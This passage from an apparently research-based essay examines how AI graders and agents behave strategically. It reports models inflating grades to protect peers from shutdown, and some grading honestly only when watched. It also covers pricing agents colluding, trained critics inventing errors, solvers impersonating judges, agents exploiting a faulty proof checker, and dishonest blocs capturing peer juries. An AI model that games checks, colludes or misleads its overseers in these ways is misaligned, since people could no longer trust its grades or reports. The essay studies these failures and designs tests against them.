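Song's team subtracted the rate at which the model inflated grades when no shutdown policy existed. If a model raised the grade in 60% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, the measured effect would be 50 percentage points. The subtraction would mostly cancel out any general tendency to grade generously or to favor the model's own family. Self-preference could otherwise have contributed to the result, because the grader and the graded agent share a model name by default, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2", and Margalit and colleagues found that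 visible names shift scores even with nothing at stake.

The subtraction doesn't remove leniency that appears whenever a prompt mentions serious consequences. Gupta and colleagues' judges became more lenient under every warning, including one that should have made them stricter. A better control would keep the word "shutdown" but reverse the rule, so that the company shuts down any agent that scores above 80%, for instance because it is too capable. Scores would then fall if graders were protecting the agent, but still rise if the mention of shutdown just made them lenient.

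Another scenario offers some evidence that models don't simply grade more leniently whenever a prompt mentions drastic consequences. In some runs, the prompt stated that nobody was monitoring the evaluation. In others, it stated that people would review the model's decisions and that the company would retrain or replace evaluators that broke its policy. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and fudged the scores when they thought nobody was. If drastic consequences alone led to leniency, the threat of replacement should have made these models more lenient. The two prompts differ in several ways, though. A model may have graded strictly to avoid detection, to protect itself, or because the monitored version put more stress on company policy.

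Prompt wording matters a great deal in this kind of research. Fortune reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found that models' efforts to preserve themselves almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of a goal. Song told Fortune that her team's prompts did not mention protecting a peer, and that the models learned about the relationship from documents.

Those documents may still act as a hint. The system prompt instructs the model to read its memory, which contains only an account of its relationship with the agent it is about to grade, so the model could reasonably infer that this history is supposed to affect the task. Song's team chose games because they have nothing to do with grading. In the follow-up, the team also tried a memory of small talk about the weather, travel, languages and astronomy, which is a good control because it shows a relationship without evidence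 of trustworthiness.

The context can affect a grader's decision more than its own stake does. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make shutdown decisions about themselves or about another agent. When the models evaluated themselves and the context mentioned no other agent, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself 1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 2% of the time. When the context included another agent, the rates rose to 43% and 83%. Each model's own shutdown was at stake in both cases, so self-interest alone can't explain the increase. Some models overrode the shutdown, some openly refused to carry it out, and some complied, and an average across models would hide these differences.

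### Has anyone tested retaliation?

No published experiment appears to have given an AI grader a bad score from a known peer and then let it grade that peer. The experiments with rings and shutdowns come close, but each lacks part of this setup.

Reviewers in the simulated conference couldn't see from their prompts who had marked them down, so they had no particular agent to punish. Reviewers outside the rings sabotaged about as often in conferences with active rings as in those without, as one would expect if they couldn't tell who was harming them.

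The shutdown scenarios do include a grader with a reason to retaliate, because the other agent has cheated it in most of their games. But the financial report scenario couldn't reveal retaliation, because the other agent already deserves a C, the lowest grade. To detect it, an experimenter would have to use a report that deserved a B and check whether graders with a bad history with the agent gave it a C more often than those with a good history. Even this would test retaliation for selfish play in a game, which may differ from retaliation for a low score.

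The closest evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play 30-round games against programs. Some programs were generous, and others used a strategy designed to extort points.

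Jung and colleagues compared how often a model cooperated after both players had cooperated and after the program had exploited it. The model had itself cooperated in both cases, so the difference measures its response to the other player. The three models that reason before they answer cooperated 49 percentage points less often after being exploited. The two ordinary instruction-following models cooperated 7 points more often on average, but this combines a 28-point increase for Meta's Llama with a 14-point decrease for Google's Gemma.

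Some models can therefore answer harm with harm, but the game can't show whether they do it for revenge or in self-defence. Defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other side does, so a model that defects after a betrayal may only be protecting itself against another one. This distinction matters for retaliatory grades because giving a low score to an agent that gave you one doesn't protect you from its next score, unless the two of you compete for rank or it can learn from the punishment.

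Jung and colleagues also added a sentence reminding Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the difference between its cooperation with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 points, mainly because its cooperation with generous programs stayed high. Its cooperation with extortionate programs collapsed with or without the reminder. The reminder had little effect on Llama.

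In a separate part of the study, models played a single round with a stranger whose public score reflected the stranger's past treatment of others. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with strangers of high reputation than with those of low reputation, and the instruction-following models 37 points more often, although none of the strangers had harmed them. An AI grader might likewise mark down a peer with a record of harsh scores, even if it had received none of them itself, and a test could mistake this for retaliation. The control line "Agent B gave agent C's work a 4" would also reveal this effect.

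The experimenter would have to report each judge's results separately. If judges react in opposite directions, as they did for Guerra and colleagues, one model's retaliation and another's leniency could cancel out in the average.

Such an experiment would be small. If repeated grades for the same work vary with a standard deviation of one point, about 63 runs per condition would detect a half-point drop 80% of the time. There would be four conditions, with either a 4 or an 8 given to either the grader or agent C, so each model would need about 250 runs. By comparison, the conferences in *When Reviews Gate Access* took 140,757 calls to language models.

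### When the prompt offers the option to cheat

The sabotage rates in that study depend on the prompt, which tells a reviewer that it may report its honest score or, for a rival, a score two levels lower. A language model may read the lower score as a legal move in a game and not as dishonest. Reviewers outside rings took 10% to 20% of their chances to sabotage, but this is weak evidence of how often a model would think of sabotage by itself. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording, and wording affects people too. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, participants sabotaged less when the instructions called it sabotage.

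Everyone saw the same option for rivals, so the menu can't explain why ring members chose sabotage more often. But members' prompts also said that they belonged to an informal alliance and listed their allies' papers. These details remained even when members were instructed to count only their own acceptances, so a model might still conclude that it should act for the alliance. Li and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as in-group bias, which other research has found in language models, but obedience to an implied request would produce the same gap. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving reviewers a group label with no purpose, such as a colour, and no option to help fellow members. If they still marked outsiders down, an implied duty to allies would be a much less likely explanation.

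A sabotage rate also doesn't measure whether the agents picked sensible targets. The prompt gave them the last round's cutoff and forecasts for their own papers, so a strategic reviewer would concentrate on rivals' papers near the cutoff, where a difference of two levels can change the decision.

The shutdown scenarios didn't give models a list of options, and some models still changed the grade. So the evidence that language models grade strategically without being prompted to is stronger for inflation than for sabotage. The design of the envelope experiment could test for sabotage without listing options or mentioning low scores for rivals. Models would grade real work on a full scale under three conditions: with no prize, with a prize that their grades can't affect, and with a prize that their grades help decide. Among the students, roughly half of the markdown appeared even when their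 marks didn't count. Only the second condition would show whether the same is true of models.

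## Training experiments: debate, critics and learned punishment

The language models in those experiments had finished training, and the prompts described their rivals and allies. Training could also teach a grader to trade favours or answer one bad grade with another, and it might then do so without any hint in the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. A language model's actions are the texts it writes, and the reward may come from an answer key, a person or another model. The program can learn only from actions it tries, and it accounts for later consequences only if the reward for an action includes them.

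### Pricing algorithms that answer a price cut

The clearest example of learned retaliation comes from pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Its only input was the pair of prices from the previous period, which made 225 situations possible. It kept a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation, and updated one entry after every period. At first it chose prices at random, and over time it increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

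Across 1,000 sessions, average profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded with a price of about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. A grader that behaved this way would respond to one harsh grade with a few harsh grades and then go back to inflating.

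As in the repeated-grading inequality, cooperation depended on memory and on how much future profits counted. When a future profit counted 35% as much as a current one, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, and most of that 16% could come from rounding to the available prices. Programs without memory also priced almost competitively. Adding competitors weakened cooperation but did not end it, with a gain of 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

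### Training time and realism

Learning took 850,000 periods in a typical set-up, which would be several years even if firms changed prices every few minutes. Firms could train their programs before using them, but cooperation didn't transfer well to new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell to about 20%. The new partners then learned to cooperate again in less than a tenth of the original time.

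Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that these experiments also assume too much coordination. The competitors all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although another pricing rule would earn more. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate this closely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use this type of algorithm.

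The point about coordination applies less to AI graders, because a developer who trains copies of one model on each other's grades starts them together with identical settings, without any conspiracy. Training time remains an obstacle, because a language model takes far longer to grade an essay than a small program takes to look up a price.

### Punishment or a reflex?

A program that lowers its price after a rival's cut may be punishing the cut or responding as it would to any unexpected change. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then switched off learning and tested how the programs responded to other changes.

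The original pattern reappeared. But when the experimenters forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same pattern from all 225 possible situations. The return to high prices therefore isn't evidence that the programs had forgiven an offence.

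Calvano and colleagues had argued against a mechanical explanation because, after a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. But a mechanical rule could also produce this pattern if it moved prices to low levels before returning them to their usual ones. In an example that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, the programs responded to any unusual pair of prices by first moving towards low prices and then raising them.

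The threat of punishment also didn't make every deviation unprofitable. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan against the partner's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies had settled, it still raised profits by 10.4%. The programs had never found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs with learning switched off, about 80% of the price increase above the competitive level disappeared.

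I think "learned retaliation" still fairly describes what happens to a rival that makes a simple cut, since the cut leads to a loss, but it poorly describes a general rule against cheating. A test of trained graders should therefore include an unexpectedly high grade as well as an unexpectedly low one, because a model that marks the other agent down after both is reacting to surprise.

### What language models learn from their rivals

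Language models can also learn to punish, depending on which rivals they train against. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in a similar market against three kinds of rival. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. In the table, a cut counts as punished if the other copy then lowered its price too and the cut lost money.

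| Rival during training | What the model learned | Copies kept prices high | Copies punished the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the model | Add a fixed markup and ignore the rival | No | No |
| A program that copies the model's last price | Keep prices high | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| A program that often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | 7 of 9 runs | 4 of 9 runs |

The first version never had a reason to tie its price to its rival's, because copies of the model didn't systematically undercut each other during training. The second learned to avoid provoking punishment but never had to punish anyone. Only the third, which trained against an undercutting program, learned a response that could deter a partner from undercutting, and it did so as a by-product of learning to exploit that program. When the reward for a price covered only the current period, even this version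 barely responded to price cuts.

The second and third versions charged almost the same prices, about twice their costs, so telling them apart required forcing a price cut. Inflated grades pose the same problem, because two panels may give equally generous scores even though only one would punish a member who graded honestly. To find out which, an organiser would have to replace a generous grade with a harsh one and watch what the recipient does next.

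The punishment was also weak. Copies of the third version could still profit from price cuts of up to 5%. Four of nine runs succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 14% to 79%. A temporary price war would have deterred the undercutting program and earned the model more than matching the program's cuts, but no language model learned to wage one without help. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut. Tran and Yu then replaced one response in ten with a price war during training. The model learned to wage price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so only in situations like those where they had forced one.

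Matching the rival's last price was easier to find because that price was already in the prompt. A grader that reads "Agent B gave you a 4" would also have a number to copy, so training may reinforce giving a 4 back more easily than any other form of retaliation. Some models might copy the number even without a reward, which is another reason to compare their grades before and after training.

### Traders that nobody trained to collude

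Models can also set high prices from a prompt alone, without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such concerns affected pricing, Fish and colleagues reset a session and inserted similar concerns into an agent's reasoning. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the paper reports that high prices also appeared with GPT-5.2.

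Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 under the same procedure, but for fewer periods and with only one of the two original prompts. The model matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Many other prompted models seemed to set prices by habit. Multiplying the currency unit by ten makes no economic difference, but it shifted six of seven models' prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels.

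Messages between agents make coordination easier, but not always profitable. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded over 30 rounds. The sellers valued each lot at $80 and the buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90. All the sellers in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
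| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with a warning that an overseer reads them | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with a threat to decommission sellers with low margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, with both the warning and the threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could message each other coordinated more, but their profits were no higher, probably because their prices were too high for some trades to go through. The uncertainty ranges for the first two prices overlap, but the effect of the threat is much clearer, and the warning hardly reduced it. The threat concerned the average price of completed trades, and the sellers pursued a higher average even when it reduced their profit. A grader facing a similar threat over its own scores might also ignore a warning that someone is checking.

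Pairing different models doesn't reliably prevent coordination. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a larger model set a high price and a smaller one followed it.

What agents write doesn't reliably predict what they will do. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but among these models only GPT-5.2 retaliated. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some members of a team a secret channel and found mismatches in both directions. Agents running on Kimi-K2 often planned to collude and then didn't. GPT-4.1-mini's messages showed little sign of collusion, yet its coalition's advantage rose by 18.5% over the baseline. Searching graders' messages for deals would raise false alarms in cases like Kimi-K2's and miss cases like GPT-4.1-mini's.

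### Why debaters have no favours to trade

In pricing, both firms profit from high prices at the customer's expense. Debate can remove this kind of shared gain because one debater's gain is the other's loss. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and that a human judge then decide which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by debating copies of themselves.

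Debate is based on the idea that a judge who couldn't solve a problem alone may still recognise a good objection. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels of an image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) writes the reward as a zero-sum game. If the first debater wins with probability *P*, its expected payoff is *P* and its opponent's is 1 − *P*. (The payoffs add up to 1 rather than 0, which changes nothing about the incentives.)

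Suppose debaters A and B have both made errors, and each can either expose the other's errors or let them pass. If both make the same choice, the judge picks each half the time. If only one exposes errors, the judge picks that debater 80% of the time. A developer may also give both debaters a bonus *b* when they agree, which happens only if both let the errors pass. The table lists A's payoff first.

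| | B exposes errors | B is lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A exposes errors | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| A is lenient | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 + *b*, 0.5 + *b* |

Without a bonus, the payoffs in every cell add up to 1. Mutual leniency earns each side 0.5, the same as mutual criticism, so the debaters gain nothing from a deal. The same is true whenever the total is fixed, because one debater can gain only what the other loses. In the repeated-grading inequality, a favour is then worth exactly as much to the receiver as the giver loses by granting it, so *g* − *c* is zero and no amount of patience can sustain the exchange.

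A bonus of 0.2 raises the payoff for mutual leniency to 0.7. A debater who exposes errors while the other is lenient still gets 0.8, so leniency isn't stable in a single debate. But if the two meet repeatedly and exposing errors ends the leniency for good, a debater who does so gains 0.1 once and loses 0.2 in every later debate. Staying lenient is then better if the next debate counts at least a third as much as the current one. If the bonus exceeds 0.3, neither debater gains by exposing errors while the other is lenient, even in a single debate, so leniency can last without memory or future meetings. Mutual criticism also remains stable, and which of the two emerges depends on what the debaters try during training.

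A judge that rates both sides higher when they are polite, or a user who approves more readily when two models agree, would have the same effect as an explicit bonus for agreement.

The argument also applies only to two sides. When three or more agents compete for a fixed total, two of them can go easy on each other and share what the third loses. This is why reviewers can still form collusion rings at a conference that accepts a fixed number of papers.

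### Critics that stop conceding

A zero-sum reward gives a critic no reason to be lenient, but it can teach the critic to attack good work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge, which didn't change during training, voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was right. The solver's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − *r*.

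Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened both when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and when it was instructed to make the strongest case against the solver. Conceding gives the judge a reason to vote for the solver, and the reward overrode the instruction to be fair.

Some of the late objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording that occasionally won a vote or two. Without a word limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the contest balanced. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. This behaviour is close to sabotage,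 although the critic argues for a low score instead of giving one.

Training with a critic improved the solver. Its best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy with the critic held up as training continued, while the solver without a critic got worse as it learned to exploit the judge.

Other training studies describe the same weakness. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises two studies. In the first, by Arnesen and colleagues, training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In the second, by Wells and colleagues, training raised accuracy in mathematics, but debaters also learned to exploit the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic in that study did this by raising spurious objections.

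As the payoff table predicts, leniency didn't emerge in Kenton and colleagues' main experiments. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic. This isn't evidence of collusion, because if a draw gives each side half a point, the total is still fixed and debaters gain nothing by arranging one.

### When the checker shares the reward

The incentives reverse if the critic earns more when the solver's work passes. Suppose the solver and critic each receive a bonus *b* whenever the critic approves an answer. The developer knows the correct verdict for a fraction *q* of the answers and gives the critic 1 point for matching it. When the critic sees a wrong answer, approval earns *b* and rejection earns *q* on average, so approval earns more whenever *b* is larger than *q*. If the developer can check one answer in ten, a bonus of 0.2 points is enough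 to make the critic approve every answer, right or wrong.

Giving an outside judge the final decision helps only if the judge is hard to fool. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver without a critic began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the training, and in almost all after 60%. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A critic that shared the solver's reward would have an incentive to write such endorsements itself, and no opponent would warn the judge. Kenton and colleagues always gave the solver and critic opposing rewards in debate, so how quickly this would happen is still unknown.

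The experiment shows that an opposed reward can overcome instructions to be lenient. In one version, the prompt told the critic to mislead the judge by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. At first the critic sometimes conceded to openly flawed mathematics. After training with the weakened judge, it frequently invented errors.

Rewarding a critic for accuracy avoids both incentives, but requires known answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this with solutions from a solver that was no longer learning. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's decisions were noisy or hard to change. A model may therefore be able to recognize good work and still earn reward more easily by persuading others that the work is bad.

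### Which conditions training supplies

Pricing experiments meet all four conditions for strategic grading, but debate experiments don't involve a lasting relationship. *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, which trains a pool of models on the scores they give each other, comes closest to training peer graders.

| Training scheme | Stake | Identifiable | Meet again | What carries the past forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
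| Pricing programs | Profit | Yes, one rival | Yes | Last period's prices and rewards that include later profits |
| Language model against an undercutting program | Profit | Yes, one rival | Yes | Past prices in the prompt and rewards that include later profits |
| Solver and critic | The judge's votes | Yes, one opponent | Yes, but each debate is separate | Changes to the model |
| *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* | Reputation and influence on training data | Only if the prompt reveals who gave the scores | Yes | Reputations and changes to the models |

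These conditions make retaliation possible, but a model may still not learn it. When Tran and Yu's model trained against a copy of itself, it had a stake, a visible rival, repeated meetings and rewards for later profits, yet it learned to ignore the rival. Similarly, if all graders start out generous, a model might never receive the harsh grades that would teach it to retaliate.

*SPARTA ALIGNMENT* trains the models' answers more directly than their grading. None of the training experiments discussed here rewards a model for the grades it receives in return for the grades it gives. The case for learned reciprocity between AI graders therefore rests on theory and the pricing experiments. A direct test could train two groups of graders on the same work, rewarding one for accuracy and the other for the scores its members receive over a long series. After training, the experimenter would replace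 one grade with an unexpectedly low or high one and compare how the two groups respond.

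## Groups of AI agents that police each other's work

Most graders in the experiments so far could only score other agents. Agents that share a workspace can also inspect each other's files, warn the rest of the group and, if the rules allow it, vote to expel a member. These powers let them catch cheating that an automatic grader misses, but also give a cheating agent new ways to harm whoever reports it.

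### One hundred agents and a faulty grader

In a case study published in September 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had not set out to study cheating. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a program check each step. They could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, where the platform saved every proof that its grader accepted. The first agent to submit an accepted proof permanently claimed that problem. The instructions forbade cheating, on penalty of rejection and zero credit, but only the grader enforced this.

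In just under an hour, the agents found valid proofs for 37 of the conjectures. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. The library saved the false proofs along with the real ones, other agents learned the method from them, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs of the remaining 34 conjectures. About 48% of the accepted proofs were therefore fraudulent.

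Only 14% of the agents cheated, 9% readily and 5% after first refusing. Another 62% never noticed, and kept working on hard proofs until no problems were left. The other 24% objected. One went through the library and told three peers that the suspicious proofs contained no mathematics. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a report and left the run. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run.

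The failure to punish cheating seems to have encouraged more of it. One agent that gave in reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff", because others had cheated without consequence. Honest agents were also at a disadvantage, since each false proof permanently removed a problem they might have solved.

The same rule makes some of the objectors' motives hard to determine. An agent that demands that the problems be reopened may care about fraud, or may want another chance at the credit. Self-interest is a poor explanation for why one agent posted a warning and then left.

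### Why an accepted cheat spreads

The platform's automatic approval may have had effects beyond advertising the method. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of approval separately, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, but allowed them to stop and explain why the task was impossible. Agents could usually read a record of their teammates' submissions.

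The table shows four comparisons, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from different experiments, so only the two figures in each row are comparable.

| What the experimenter added | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |
| One teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 44% | 96% |
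| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat | 96% | 68% |
| An honest teammate's warning about a cheat that had no label | 64% | 21% |

A single sentence about how acceptance works was enough to start the cheating, before any agent had seen another cheat. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest teammate had posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

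Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may signal that cheating is allowed, or it may simply give agents working code for a test that honest code can't pass. Both seem to play a part. Changing only the label changed how many agents cheated, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which supports the second.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record, 34% cheated anyway. Seeing the rejected cheats may not have caused this, because 33% of agents in a different experiment cheated when the record was still empty.

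These results point to a harm from inflated grades that the theory of favours leaves out. When a grader passes an ally's faulty work, the work gets the same "accepted" label as it would from an honest mistake, and everyone who builds on the record sees that label. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions carried no labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

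The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another study that Vaid cites, the companies ranked in the opposite order, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### What sanctions changed

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (December 4, 2026), gave groups of 100 agents the same kind of task and the power to act on what they found. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* reports that most of the agents ran on two Gemini 4 models and that more than 200 simulations covered 37 conditions.

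Without sanctions, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent, much as in the first study. With sanctions, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the tests, and no honest agent was sanctioned. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor each other. Agents in the first study were already willing to object, so they mainly lacked a way to enforce their objections.

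Expelling an agent can contain harm even if it deters no other agent. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, distinguishes deterring harmful behaviour from containing it, and argues that sanctions on agents without memory can only contain it. Two other results also suggest that sanctions may do little to deter agents. In Vaid's experiment, about two thirds of agents copied a cheat even though the record showed that an audit had caught and penalised its author. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin simulated a town of agents running on xAI's Grok, where one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. However, a prompt had set up the agent with 54 sanctions as an offender, so it may have been unusually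 hard to deter.

Written rules without enforcement do little in other settings as well. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites results from simulated markets in which an enforced governance structure cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a prompt that forbade collusion made no reliable difference.

Agents don't always use the power to expel, even when the group would benefit. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had agents write and vote on laws for a shared fishery that sometimes couldn't feed everyone. They readily drafted laws that removed members, but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview named the member it would remove at once, and 55% of the time when it postponed the removal until a future crisis. Those members had done nothing wrong,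 so voters may be less reluctant to expel a proven cheat. But the result suggests a jury's verdict could depend on how the organiser presents the case.

### The chance of a dishonest jury

The sanctions in the DeepMind follow-up failed when about half the agents belonged to a coordinated dishonest bloc. The bloc could take over the peer juries and use them to remove honest agents.

A short calculation shows why half is the critical share. Suppose an organiser draws an odd number *m* of jurors at random from a large population, a fraction *p* of which belongs to the bloc. Bloc members always vote together, honest jurors always vote correctly, and a simple majority decides. The chance that the bloc controls the jury is the sum of

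C(*m*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *k*)

over every *k* from (*m* + 1)/2 to *m*, where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *m*. With three jurors and a bloc of 30%, the chance of exactly two bloc members is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and the chance of three is 0.3³ = 0.027. Together, that makes about 22%.

| Bloc's share of agents | 3 jurors | 9 jurors | 21 jurors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
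| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 22% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 83% |

Drawing the jury from only 100 agents moves these figures slightly further from 50%. Larger juries protect honest agents while the bloc is a minority but hurt them once it is a majority.

The figures are for a single trial, and a bloc that can bring the same charge repeatedly is much more likely to win a conviction. With a 30% share and nine jurors, it has a 65% chance of convicting an honest agent at least once in ten trials with fresh juries. With 21 jurors, the chance is still 23%. A system with peer juries therefore needs a limit on repeated charges or a penalty for charges that fail.

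Expulsions also change the bloc's share of the population. If a bloc of 40 agents in a population of 100 expels 20 honest ones, it makes up half of the remaining 80. Meanwhile, honest juries will be expelling members of the bloc. With nine jurors and a bloc of 40%, honest agents control 73% of juries and the bloc 27%, so the bloc must bring nearly three times as many charges to expel honest agents as fast as it loses its own members. That may not be hard, because honest agents accuse only after finding a fraud.

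Requiring more than a simple majority to convict protects both honest agents and cheats. If six of nine jurors must agree instead of five, a bloc of 30% of the agents convicts an honest agent in 2.5% of trials, down from 9.9%. But the honest jurors also convict a cheat from the bloc less often, in 73% of trials instead of 90%.

According to EconoTimes, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary peer juries. A bloc can't gain seats by recruiting more members if the organiser doesn't draw jurors from the whole population. An independent juror who isn't competing with the defendant also gains no advantage from a conviction. The impartial rules for prizes are meant to remove the same kind of advantage.

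The protection lasts only as long as the jurors stay independent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested agents from three organisations, one of which acted as host and decided which reports were true. An honest host kept crime at zero. A cheating host upheld all 55 of its own side's false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. When each organisation instead checked a shared record of signed actions for itself, the same cheats produced no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind that record, although they published their plans for each study before running it. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol.

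### False reports as a weapon

An agent can remove a rival without the help of a bloc if a single accusation is enough. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents that compete for votes on social media, chatbots that compete for users, and fishing firms that share a lake. Half of the agents in each group ran on a model made less trustworthy by further training on unrelated material, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest system a report immediately removed the accused agent.

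In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the others, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as rule-breakers. Only the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning that reports could eliminate competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. In the fishing simulation, badly trained agents reported mostly real violations.

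Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. Removing any competitor frees votes or users for the others, whether or not that competitor follows the rules. But in a fishery, the most harmful rival is the one that takes too many fish, so reporting accurately also serves the reporter's own interest. The pattern fits strategic reporting, although the three simulations differ in many respects besides the payoff. It also means that we can infer little about an agent's motive from the accuracy of its report.

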